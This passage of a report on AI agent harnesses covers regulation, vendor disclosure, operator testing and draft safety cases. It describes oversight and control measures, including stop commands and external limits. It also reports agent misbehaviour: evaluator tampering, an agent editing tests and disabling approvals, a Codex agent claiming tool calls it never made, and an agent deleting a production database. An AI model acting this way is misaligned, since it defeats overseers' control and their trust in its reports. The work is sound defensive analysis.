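| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Human overseers can understand the relevant capacities and limits | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority | No |
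| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Provider | Nothing directly, but the provider documents how the software components fit together | The provider must describe its structure |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Nothing about operators | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Nothing about operators | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Nothing about operators | No |
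| Singapore's framework for agents | Organisations that use agents, voluntarily | Users know what the agent can do and how it commonly fails | No |

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand" its "relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much.

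The word "enabled" puts the duty on the provider, who could comply even if an overseer never read the instructions. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people. The phrase "capacities and limitations" describes behaviour, much like the aviation rule on cockpit equipment, so an overseer doesn't need to know how the code produces it. But some limitations come from the harness. For example, Ask mode doesn't cover background subagents. An overseer who doesn't know this has missed a relevant limitation, even if they know the model's weaknesses well.

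The stop requirement may be harder to meet than it looks, because the system has to halt in a safe state. Joshi's harness reported that it had aborted a command while the command kept running, so it would fail.

Under Article 25, a company can also become a provider unintentionally, by changing the intended purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company that set up a general agent to screen job applicants could then have to give the authorities a description of an architecture that its vendor had never shown it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring knowledge of the whole harness, but the requirement applies to the organisation. The individual overseer still needs to know only the system's capacities and limits.

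None of this is urgent for most operators. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The parcel company's agent, which fixes billing code and answers questions about deliveries, probably isn't high-risk.

The three American laws deal with catastrophic risks from the largest models and put their main duties on the companies that develop them. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Operators may eventually learn more about their vendors through these laws, but the laws don't make anyone who merely runs an agent responsible for understanding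 it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published in January 2026, is more useful to an operator. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access, deciding which actions need a person's approval, and training the people who approve them to recognise common failures. It advises organisations to check regularly whether this oversight still works. That is close to the behavioural understanding that pilots need, though the framework is voluntary.

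### What vendors disclose

An operator can't learn an agent's limits from its vendor if the vendor doesn't publish them. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information on 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025, covering 45 fields for each. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of those gaps, 135 were among the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, so 56% of these fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest.

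Agents that businesses set up to run their own processes had the largest gaps, with 66% of safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Some of these business agents start work when an email arrives or a database changes, without anyone watching, so their operators may need the information most.

| What the vendor had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
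| The source code of the harness | 7 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Sandboxing or a separate virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
| Tests by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although one of the paper's case studies implies that only two had them. For the rest, an assessor might have only a report on the underlying model, which can't show the effect of a particular set of tools and permissions. Staufer and colleagues make the same point about agents that a business builds on another company's platform. The platform company can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour.

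These figures probably understate what vendors know and what they would tell a paying customer. The researchers used only public information, mostly in English and Mandarin, and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some vendors have published more since then.

Openness about safety is also separate from openness about the harness. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but Anthropic doesn't make it open source. An operator could therefore learn a fair amount about the agent's limits without being able to read its harness.

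If operators had to understand the full harness from public information, they could consider at most 7 of the 30 agents. Codex is one of the 7, but OpenAI's server supplies instructions that aren't in the published code.

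## How to test whether operators understand, and what it costs

Even if vendors disclosed everything about their agents, operators might not absorb it. Two surveys, two experiments and some usage data, all published in 2026, cover parts of operators' understanding, and the results are mostly discouraging. None of the research described here measured how well operators understand a whole harness.

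### What operators understand now

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they understand their agents and respond to permission requests. It then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave. In the interviews, where practitioners had to explain themselves, almost half described partial understanding or none.

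The interviewees were most sure about what they could see. One said you can't really see what subagents are doing or which instructions they are using. Another had refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

Only 48% of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skim them, 21% approve by default, and a third had become less careful over time (respondents could choose more than one answer).

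Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code. For individual types, it ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or outside tools. Only 20% of the developers log or audit what their agents do, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write.

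Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. Wu and colleagues point out that it can also be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk action without looking closely.

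Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic explains both changes by saying that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the data whether users interrupted at the right moments, or how often they should have interrupted and didn't. The data also come from one vendor and predate August 2026, when Claude Code began to make review by a second model the default.

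Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

The second model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught 6. If the model and the testers had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Adding this kind of human review to the model's review would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers protecting their own projects would probably do better than paid testers in a practice environment, and Anthropic published the result to argue for its automatic mode. Still, a safety case that relies on people to approve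 each command needs much better evidence than a record that someone approved it.

### Why records and self-ratings are weak evidence

Manuals, training records and operators' ratings of their own understanding are the easiest evidence to put in a safety case. But a manual shows only what operators could have learned, and a training record shows only that they attended.

Self-ratings come closer, but people are bad at telling when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks provided but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated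 their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed, but programming skill did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Ratings of thoroughness were a little more useful than ratings of confidence, but only for comparing the same person's work on different defects, so an assessor can't use them to set a pass mark. People who fixed one silent defect and missed the other generally said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they fixed.

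These participants were checking code, and nobody asked them about the harness. But there is no obvious reason why people would judge their knowledge of permission modes any better. A team therefore has to test what its operators can do. In the three tests below, operators have to predict what the deployment will do, find a fault in its configuration, and stop the deployment in time.

### Predicting what the deployment will do

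1. Make a copy of the deployment with the same versions and settings but fake data.
2. Describe a situation that the operator could meet, including the permission mode, recent notices and the agent's task.
3. Ask what can happen next and what the operator could do about it. The operator answers and gives a reason before seeing the result.
4. Run the situation in the copy. A script can take the model's place and request the same action every time.
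5. Count the answer as wrong if the operator expected a protection that didn't exist or relied on a command that didn't work. Record excessive caution separately.

Operators' answers should be checked against a copy of the system, because the documentation may be wrong. The questions should be about what the harness permits, since nobody can reliably predict what the model will do. If a second model reviews commands, "it might approve this or block it" is a correct answer.

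Some of the scenarios must be harmless, or an operator could pass by treating everything as dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a useful pattern. Its participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. The experiment used two orders so that the unwanted actions didn't cluster at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that participants explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions.

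### Choosing scenarios in which features interact

Ordinary situations rarely contain the combinations of features that cause trouble, so the team has to construct some, starting from the inventory. Two features are worth combining if they read or change the same thing, or if one can switch off a protection the other relies on.

For example, suppose the four-state agent, whose Ask mode doesn't cover background subagents, also compacts long conversations. Suppose too that a hook stops every agent's edit tool from changing the price file but doesn't cover shell commands. These four features have two settings each, so five scenarios are enough to include every pair of settings.

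| Mode | Background subagent | Compacted? | How the change would be made | Could the price file change without a question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | None | No | Edit tool | No |
| Ask | Running | Yes | Shell command | Yes |
| Auto | None | Yes | Shell command | Yes |
| Auto | Running | No | Shell command | Yes |
| Auto | Running | Yes | Edit tool | No |

However, an operator who knew only that shell commands get past the hook would answer all five correctly without understanding Ask mode. A scenario with a shell command in Ask mode and no subagent running would reveal this gap, because the agent would ask first. Testing every pair of features isn't enough when a safety claim depends on three at once. Here the mode, the subagent and the method have only eight combinations, so the team can test all of them. Compaction doesn't affect this answer, but the team can use the same scenarios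 to ask operators whether the agent may have lost an early instruction.

The order of events needs to vary too. For example, the subagent should sometimes start before the switch to Ask mode and sometimes after it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list all the possible action sequences of an agent designed to work without step-by-step instructions, so no set of scenarios will cover everything. The prediction test is therefore much better evidence for a claim about what a permission mode protects than for a claim that operators can foresee whatever the agent might do.

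### How many scenarios are enough

Suppose an operator has a probability p of making a wrong prediction in each scenario. The chance of getting n scenarios right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An operator who is wrong 5% of the time has about a 4.9% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of getting 59 predictions in a row right, and one who is wrong more often has a smaller chance. So 59 correct predictions in a row support, at 95% confidence, an error rate below 5%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Twenty in a row support only a rate below about 14%.

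An error rate of 5% isn't especially low. Someone who made 100 such judgements a day would get about five of them wrong.

Good operators will also often fail this test. An operator whose true error rate is 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 scenarios without a mistake. If the team decides in advance to use 93 scenarios and allow one mistake, a pass supports the same claim, and that operator's chance of passing rises to 76%.

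A group's result doesn't automatically apply to each member. If four developers each get 15 scenarios right, the 60 correct answers support an average error rate below 5%. But each developer's 15 answers support only a rate below about 18%. If any of them may run the agent alone, each needs the full test.

All of this assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations operators face, and that one answer doesn't affect the next. A team could draw the scenarios from last month's session logs. Scenarios built to include interactions don't count towards the 59, because the team chose them for being difficult.

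The team needs both sets. Suppose one in every 100 real situations involves Ask mode with a subagent running, and an operator always gets it wrong. A set of 59 random scenarios has a 55% chance of not including that situation. If that one mistake could expose a customer's data, the operator shouldn't pass, however good their average is.

### Finding a planted fault

For the second test, someone other than the operator changes one setting in the copy. They might move a rule so that the system allows something it used to refuse, or put the network policy where any developer can override it. They could also introduce a rule that allows any Python command. Many Claude Code users have such rules, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

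The operator gets the safety claims and a fixed amount of time, perhaps an hour, to say whether the deployment still meets them, show the evidence and repair any fault. Some copies of the deployment should have no fault, so that operators can't do well by always reporting one.

Tests are more useful when they score separately whether operators check the work, whether they find evidence of a defect, and whether they understand that evidence. An operator who never looks at the right file needs different training from one who looks at it and misreads it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks. But they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 of them, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

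The team should plant several kinds of fault and report the result for each, because finding one easy fault proves very little. In the experiment, the share of silent defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The team should also use new faults when it repeats the test. Participants improved from 28% to 51% in the second round, after seeing their first results, perhaps partly because they expected a trap.

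The timing of planted faults may also affect the results. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain. Leaving some uneventful work between planted faults would still be prudent, because real faults don't usually occur just after a warning.

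### Stopping or correcting the agent in time

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a case in which a coding agent in Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The time limit for the third test should depend on how quickly the agent can do harm, even if most operators can't meet it.

For example, suppose the parcel company lets an agent update one price per second and can tolerate 30 wrong prices. The agent must stop within 30 seconds of the first wrong price. If the harness takes 10 seconds to halt the agent, the operator has 20 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it.

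1. Start a realistic task in the copy, without telling the operator when anything will go wrong.
2. Trigger the problem and start the clock at the first harmful action.
3. Stop the clock when the changes stop, according to a log that the agent can't edit. A message saying "aborted" is not enough, as Joshi found.
4. Ask the operator to undo the damage, then check everything the agent changed, including anything that the harness can't rewind.

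A failure here isn't necessarily the operator's fault. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists a separate kind of failure in which somebody recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but doesn't regain control. More training won't fix a broken stop command. It probably won't help against a deletion that takes nine seconds either, so the team would need to deny the agent permission to delete the database, or keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

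### What it would cost to read everything

A team could have its operators read the whole harness instead of running these tests. The table assumes that a careful reader covers 150 lines an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. The approximate line counts come from Barbaste and colleagues.

| What the operator reads | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in mini-SWE-agent | 100 | 40 minutes |
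| mini-SWE-agent's main source tree | 5,000 | 33 hours |
| A large harness | 500,000 | About 3,300 hours, or nearly two years |
| Codex | 1.1 million | About 7,300 hours, or four years |

The reading rate is an assumption, but even someone who read twice as fast would need two years for Codex. At the assumed rate, ten people could divide the code and finish in about five months. Each would have read a tenth of a program that had changed in the meantime, and possibly no one would have noticed how the parts interact.

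A team can examine a harness in more depth than behavioural tests allow without reading every line. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) identified the main parts of five harnesses from their documentation, traced each part to the source code, and assigned every file to one part. With such a map, a team could closely read only the files that enforce the limits its safety case relies on. If those files came to 10,000 lines, reading them would take about 67 hours.

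One person can therefore read a minimal harness, or the settings, hooks and instructions of a typical deployment. If the source is available, a team can map a large harness and study the parts that matter most. Only a vendor can reasonably be expected to have staff who have together read all of a large harness, and even there, probably no one person has read it all.

The tests take much less time. At two minutes per scenario, an operator can finish 59 scenarios in about two hours and 299 in about ten. Building the copy and writing the scenarios will probably take longer, but the same copy and scenarios can be used for several operators.

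### What AI help changes

An AI model can search a million lines of code far faster than a person can read them, and one found the Claude Code caching bug that human reviewers missed. With a model's help, one person could make the map of a large harness. Models are especially useful for questions whose answers someone can check, such as "what else can write to this file?" The operator can ask for the file and line number behind each answer, then try the write in the copy. A model can also suggest scenarios and faults for the tests.

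A general explanation of how the harness works is harder to check. Dykstra warns that an AI's account of what a system did can omit things or misstate the real cause, and that it sounds about as fluent when it is poorly grounded as when it is well grounded. He sees the greatest risk where the same workflow produces both a conclusion and the evidence for it, which is the case when an agent explains its own harness. For example, OpenCode's model could sincerely tell an operator that it must read a file before editing it, although nothing enforces that rule. Someone who can plant text in the agent's input may also be able to change the explanation.

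Asking an agent to check its own work didn't help much in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment either. In 23 of the silent-defect tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to "check" the code, and at most two of those tasks ended with the defect fixed. A model from another vendor might avoid some of the agent's mistakes, but it would still be misled if it read the same inaccurate documentation.

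An operator may also learn nothing from an accurate explanation. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents did better on their initial task but understood the code less well. If the operator at the parcel company has 20 seconds to stop the price updates, they won't have time to ask an assistant what the stop command covers.

The fairest test gives an operator the same help and time limits they will have at work. If that help includes an assistant, the operator can use it, but the result then applies to the two together and may not hold if the assistant changes. The assistant should give a wrong explanation in some scenarios, because otherwise testers can't distinguish an operator who checks its answers from one who repeats them.

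## How to write the requirement and keep it true as the system changes

If an operator gets 59 predictions in a row right, that is good evidence that they know what the harness permits, but very weak evidence that they understand all of it. A team therefore has to decide what its safety case will claim about people before it chooses the tests. There are four main options:

- **A:** Every operator understands the whole harness.
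- **B:** Named people fully understand the trusted base, and every operator can predict how the rest of the harness behaves.
- **C:** Each role has a stated partial understanding, and the case records what nobody understands.
- **D:** The case claims nothing about understanding. It relies on limits outside the agent and on test results.

### A: operators understand the whole harness

An assessor could check this claim by picking any part of the harness and asking any operator to explain it. Operators must be able to read every part, which rules out Claude Code and the current Codex. An operator can learn the hundred-line agent in less than an hour but would need years to learn Codex.

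The best argument for A is that partial understanding requires someone to decide which parts matter, and the operator who studied only the .env hook chose wrongly. A also discourages unnecessary features, because everyone must learn each one before the agent can run. The loss of capability may also be small, at least for routine coding, although the choice of harness can affect cost. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that the cost per task in Liu and Han's tests varied up to threefold between harnesses running the same model.

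Option A fails when operators overestimate how well they understand the system, as people often do, and any update can make their claim to understand it false. It also requires no protections, so Zechner's minimal harness would satisfy it even though that harness runs any command. Option A suits a small, unchanging harness that does routine work on a machine its operators can do without.

### B: named people understand the trusted base

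Here the assessor asks for a list of the parts that the safety limits depend on, the people who understand each part, and tests showing that the limits hold. Operators take the prediction test. If the trusted base is a file permission and a separate user account, an engineer might check it in an afternoon, and most harness updates won't affect it. Checking takes much more work if the trusted base includes the harness's own sandbox.

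B fails when the list is incomplete, as it was for the .env file. As in the prediction test, "predict" means to predict what the harness permits. B suits agents that can do serious damage, but only through a few routes that people can study and test.

### C: each role understands its part

C makes Dykstra's accountable partial understanding a requirement. The evidence is a list of what each role must know, a test of that knowledge, and a register of what remains unknown. A company can meet this requirement even if parts of its agent are closed. Most of the work is keeping the records current.

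The company may write everything down and change nothing. Dykstra wants each unknown to lead to an action, such as another test or a narrower permission. Acceptance of some unknowns should also expire, because an unknown that is tolerable in an emergency may be unacceptable in long-term use. C also sets no minimum for what operators must know, so a company could write that its operators need to know only whom to phone, and then truthfully report that they know it. C suits organisations in which several teams and vendors each control part of the agent, as long as somebody is responsible for how the parts combine.

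### D: external limits and test results

The case for D is strong. Brooker argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* that agents are useful because they are flexible, and that this flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by controlling how they reason. Brooker would put a fixed layer of control "outside the agent" to decide which tools the agent can call and how. If that layer allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the company knows the maximum the agent can refund, whatever text an attacker plants in the prompt. D also doesn't rely on human attention, which failed badly in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

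But someone still has to understand the limits. Brooker's sample rule lets an account called refund-agent issue refunds of less than 500. On its own, the rule would also allow a thousand refunds of 499. Brooker adds that the tools themselves must not have unexpected side effects that an agent could exploit. (Brooker works at Amazon Web Services, which sells the control layer in the example.)

Test results can also be falsely reassuring. Xiong and colleagues' tool found bugs in the agents' latest releases, so the developers had shipped those bugs despite their own tests. Some harms, such as an unwanted change to a public interface, are also hard to express as a limit. D suits an agent whose possible harms can all be expressed as simple limits, such as one that works in a disposable container.

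### The four wordings against three known failures

This table gives a judgement of how each wording would have done if a team had applied it honestly.

| Wording | Caching bug in Claude Code | Edits lost after compaction in Codex | Test network with open internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: whole harness | Avoided, because operators can't read the source and so couldn't have used the agent | Probably caught, because operators would know that summaries can omit edits | Missed, because the harness wasn't at fault |
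| B: trusted base | Missed, but the limits would have held | Caught if the prediction test covered compaction | Caught if the trusted base included the network barrier and somebody tested it |
| C: stated roles | Missed, though a recorded unknown might have sped up the search | Caught if somebody's role included checking the files | Caught if the record showed that nobody had tested the connection |
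| D: limits and tests | Missed unless a test resumed an idle session, but the limits would have held | Missed, because forgetting earlier work breaks no limit | Caught if a test tried to reach the internet |

None of the wordings would reliably have led the team to find the caching bug in an agent it was using. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had the source code, took two weeks to fix it. But the bug didn't expand what the agent was allowed to do, so external limits would have contained its effects.

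The test network shows the risk of relying on D, which the models' operators were in effect already doing. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained, and this one wasn't. Anthropic later found that a second barrier, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

### A draft for an agent with production access

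Suppose the parcel company sets up a separate Codex agent to repair its billing code and deploy the repairs. B fits this agent because the agent could do a lot of damage but has only one intended route to the live system, a deployment service. The company's engineers wrote that service, and it runs on a server the agent can't log into.

The service sends up to 500 invoices an hour through newly changed code and runs the old code alongside it for comparison. It withdraws the change after four hours unless a developer has confirmed it. A wrong invoice is one with the wrong total, recipient or contents.

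**Top claim**

In the listed configuration, a wrong change by the agent reaches at most 2,000 invoices unless a developer confirms it, and each developer confirms fewer than 1 in 20 wrong changes. No change can alter or delete customer records, or send them anywhere except onto an invoice.

| Subclaim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can affect the live system only through the deployment service | An inventory of its accounts and tools; a script that tries every other known route before each session and fails | An attempt that succeeds; a new tool; a live password in a file the agent can read |
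| 2. The service enforces its limits and handles one new change at a time | Two named engineers have read all the code that does this; a deliberately wrong change stopped at 2,000 invoices | An edit to the service; a way for the agent to confirm its own change |
| 3. The billing code can't alter or delete customer records, or send them elsewhere | The database permissions and network rules; test changes that tried each of these and failed | A wider permission; a new network connection |
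| 4. Each developer confirms fewer than 1 in 20 wrong changes | Each of the four developers judged 59 wrong changes mixed with 59 harmless ones, and confirmed no wrong ones | A kind of mistake that the test didn't include; an untested developer |
| 5. Operators know which of their own actions would open another route | Prediction tests that include enabling a plugin and pasting a password into a session | A wrong answer about such an action; an update that changes a right answer |

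The argument is that every change has to pass through the service, so it can affect at most 2,000 invoices unless somebody confirms it. The developers' test results are the evidence for the rate of wrong confirmations. The restrictions on the billing code protect the records even if the agent writes hostile code. Subclaim 5 is necessary because an operator could open another route between two runs of the script.

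Subclaim 3 is easy to forget when restricting the agent's own account. The code the agent writes runs with the billing system's permissions, so an agent that can't open the customer database could still write a repair that deletes it.

The 59 correct judgements support subclaim 4 only if the planted mistakes resemble real ones. The test takes each developer about ten hours, at five minutes per change.

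The top claim also covers only one change at a time. If the agent made six wrong changes in a row, they could affect 12,000 invoices in a day. So after the service withdraws a change, it should accept no more changes until a developer has looked at what went wrong.

The draft case lists OpenAI's instructions and the compacted summaries as unknown, and it includes no claim to understand Codex. The limits hold whatever those instructions and summaries contain. The company should also write down Dykstra's condition that the agent must not control the approval rules, the logs or the tests that people use to judge its work.

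### The same draft for a read-only research agent

Now suppose the company wants an agent to read public web pages and write reports on delivery regulations. It runs in a container that the company deletes after each session. The top claim is that nothing it does can alter the company's systems or disclose its data. This needs only two subclaims:

1. The container holds no company data or passwords. The evidence is a list of its contents.
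2. The container can't reach the company's network. The evidence is a test from inside it.

The case makes no claim about operators, so this is wording D, although the person who sets up the container has to understand it. The case fails if somebody copies a folder of contracts into the container as background for the agent. Read-only access doesn't prevent a leak, because an agent can put private text into a search query or a web address.

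The draft also doesn't cover whether the reports are true. If managers will act on them, the case needs a separate claim that they are accurate, and the agent's own account of its checks can't be the evidence for it. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex agent that said it had started a program, opened a browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The agent had no permission to use those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls.

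### How quickly harnesses change

Both drafts describe a fixed configuration, but harnesses don't stay fixed for long. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April 2026 and again in July. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral Vibe from 35,600 to 63,000. At the reading speed of 150 lines an hour assumed earlier, keeping up with Codex's growth alone would have taken 37 hours of reading a day. Aider changed much less, with only 18 updates to its code in the same period.

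Some of the changes affected rules that operators would reasonably have learned. Mistral Vibe's prompt used to forbid the model to commit code (record changes in the project's history). By July the prompt had dropped that rule and explained how to commit. Codex's instructions for an older model included a similar rule, but those for its newest models didn't, so an operator could lose the rule just by switching models.

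Barbaste and colleagues conclude that inventories of tools and features go out of date within weeks, while descriptions of a harness's basic structure have so far stayed accurate for longer. But they had to revise three of their broader findings after three months. Where possible, a safety case should rely on facts that change slowly. For example, "the agent's account can't write to this file" will probably stay true longer than "the prompt includes an instruction not to write to this file".

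Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions between 20 April and 18 September, roughly six a week. Repeating a two-hour prediction test for each would take every operator about 12 hours a week. Most releases probably wouldn't change any of the test's answers, but some would. The version of 18 September began reading a file called AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. If a team had written AGENTS.md for a different agent, the instructions in it would now enter Claude Code's prompt too.

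### Agents that change their own harness

An agent can also change its own harness. In Hermes, a background agent writes and revises skills after finishing tasks. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah, 2026) describes harnesses that go further by diagnosing their own failures and writing, testing and deploying repairs. One failure Shah warns about is evaluator tampering, where the agent raises its score by changing how it is scored.

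Gertler and colleagues give a three-step example of how this could weaken a safety case. An agent edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. If each step is logged as "self-improvement", a reader can't tell that the last two removed a protection.

In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) separate proposing a change from admitting it, and note that admitted changes persist into later runs. A safety case can likewise let the agent propose anything but require somebody or something outside its control to decide what to admit. How strict that decision should be depends on the change. A new saved note can mislead the model, but the harness still permits the same actions. A new tool or permission can immediately make an operator's previously correct predictions wrong, so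 it needs a review and new tests before anyone uses it.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating such changes like changes to safety-critical software, with repeated tests, a small-scale trial and a way to undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives similar rules for skills, under which a person reviews each skill before it enters the permanent library and the system records who or what wrote it.

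The guide also suggests, too optimistically, that an agent can't exceed its original scope if its new skills use only approved tools. The parcel company had approved both the database tool and the ticket tool, and the leak came from using them together. A skill called "answer address queries" could have made that leak routine.

An agent that can rewrite its harness can also delete protections written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore advises keeping safeguards outside the harness and reviewing evolved code before use. The agent could make A false within minutes of the last review. B can stay true if the agent can't alter the trusted base, but only if the operators' predictions don't depend on the parts it can rewrite.

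### How long a false claim can last

Dykstra proposes measuring invalidation latency, the time from a change until people or the system detect that a claim no longer holds. If a tool gains a new permission on Monday and somebody marks the affected claim as doubtful on Thursday, the latency is three days.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of this for agent deployments. The nearest stand-in is how long Anthropic took to fix its three Claude Code changes in spring 2026: 34 days for the lower reasoning setting, 15 days for the caching bug and 4 days for the limit on replies.

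These figures are rough and err in different directions. Anthropic had to recognise each problem before repairing it, so its latency was shorter than these figures. An operator who learned the causes only from Anthropic's account of 23 April would have waited 28 days for the caching bug and 7 for the limit on replies. Claude Code notified users of the lower setting when it changed, so an attentive operator could have reconsidered the safety case that day, without waiting the 34 days.

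Problems can go undetected for much longer when nobody complains. The earliest known break-in from the misconfigured tests was in January 2026, and Anthropic began the review that uncovered the problem on 23 July, at least 173 days later. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

How much latency a team can accept depends on how fast the agent can do harm:

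acceptable latency = tolerable harm / harm per day

If a false claim could cause 100 wrong invoices a day and the company can tolerate 500, it has five days to notice and stop the agent, so a weekly check would be too slow. A new route to the live system could cause enormous harm in a day, so the company checks for one before each session.

A team can measure its own latency by deliberately changing a copy of the deployment. Dykstra suggests altering a prompt, changing a tool's permissions or cutting off a log, then timing how long someone takes to identify the affected claims.

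### Rules for keeping the case true

Lee and colleagues offer a claim for systems that change often: "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." To support it, a team shows that the update went through change control, that the system is no less safe than before, and that safety measurements stay within limits set in advance. For an agent, the team should also show that operators' predictions are still right. It should compare each version with both the previous version and the one it first assessed, because small declines can add up to a large one.

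The parcel company could adopt four rules.

The company pins what it can, namely the versions of Codex, the model, the outside tools and the skills. Vats and Golev recommend reporting the full harness specification with any comparison of models, and a test of operators needs the same record. Pinned versions keep their security holes, so the company upgrades once a month, or sooner for an urgent repair. It can't pin the instructions that OpenAI's server sends, so it runs the same set of requests every day and looks for unexpected differences.

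One named person should read the release notes and tell operators only about changes that affect a claim in the safety case or an answer in the prediction test. If operators received every release note, they would probably stop reading them. Vendors can help by making fewer surprising changes. After the April failures, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to release more gradually any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

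**Retest when a claim is in doubt.** The numbers in this table refer to the subclaims in the draft.

| Trigger | Subclaims in doubt | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| A new Codex version or model | 1, 4, 5 | Repeat the route check; retest affected predictions and a sample of wrong changes |
| A new tool, plugin or skill | 1, 5 | Add it to the inventory; check for new routes; write new scenarios |
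| An edit to the deployment service | 2 | Both engineers read it and repeat the test |
| A new permission or connection for the billing system | 3 | Repeat the attempts to alter, delete and send records |
| A developer confirms a wrong change | 4 | Find out why; add that kind of mistake to the test |
| A new developer, or a test over 90 days old | 4, 5 | That developer takes the tests |
| An unexplained difference in the daily requests | 1, 4, 5 | Find out what changed |

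The company also needs a trigger for when a vendor stops maintaining its product. During Xiong and colleagues' study, the coding agent Roo Code closed its public repository to new bug reports, so the researchers couldn't report their findings there.

**The agent's authority should shrink when understanding lapses.** Dykstra argues that an agent should have less authority as the evidence weakens, and that people must set the rules in advance. At the parcel company, the deployment service stores the date of each developer's last test and a list of subclaims in doubt. If any subclaim is in doubt, or nobody on duty has a current test, the service withdraws any unconfirmed change and accepts no new ones. The agent can still suggest repairs, and a developer can still fix an urgent billing bug by hand.
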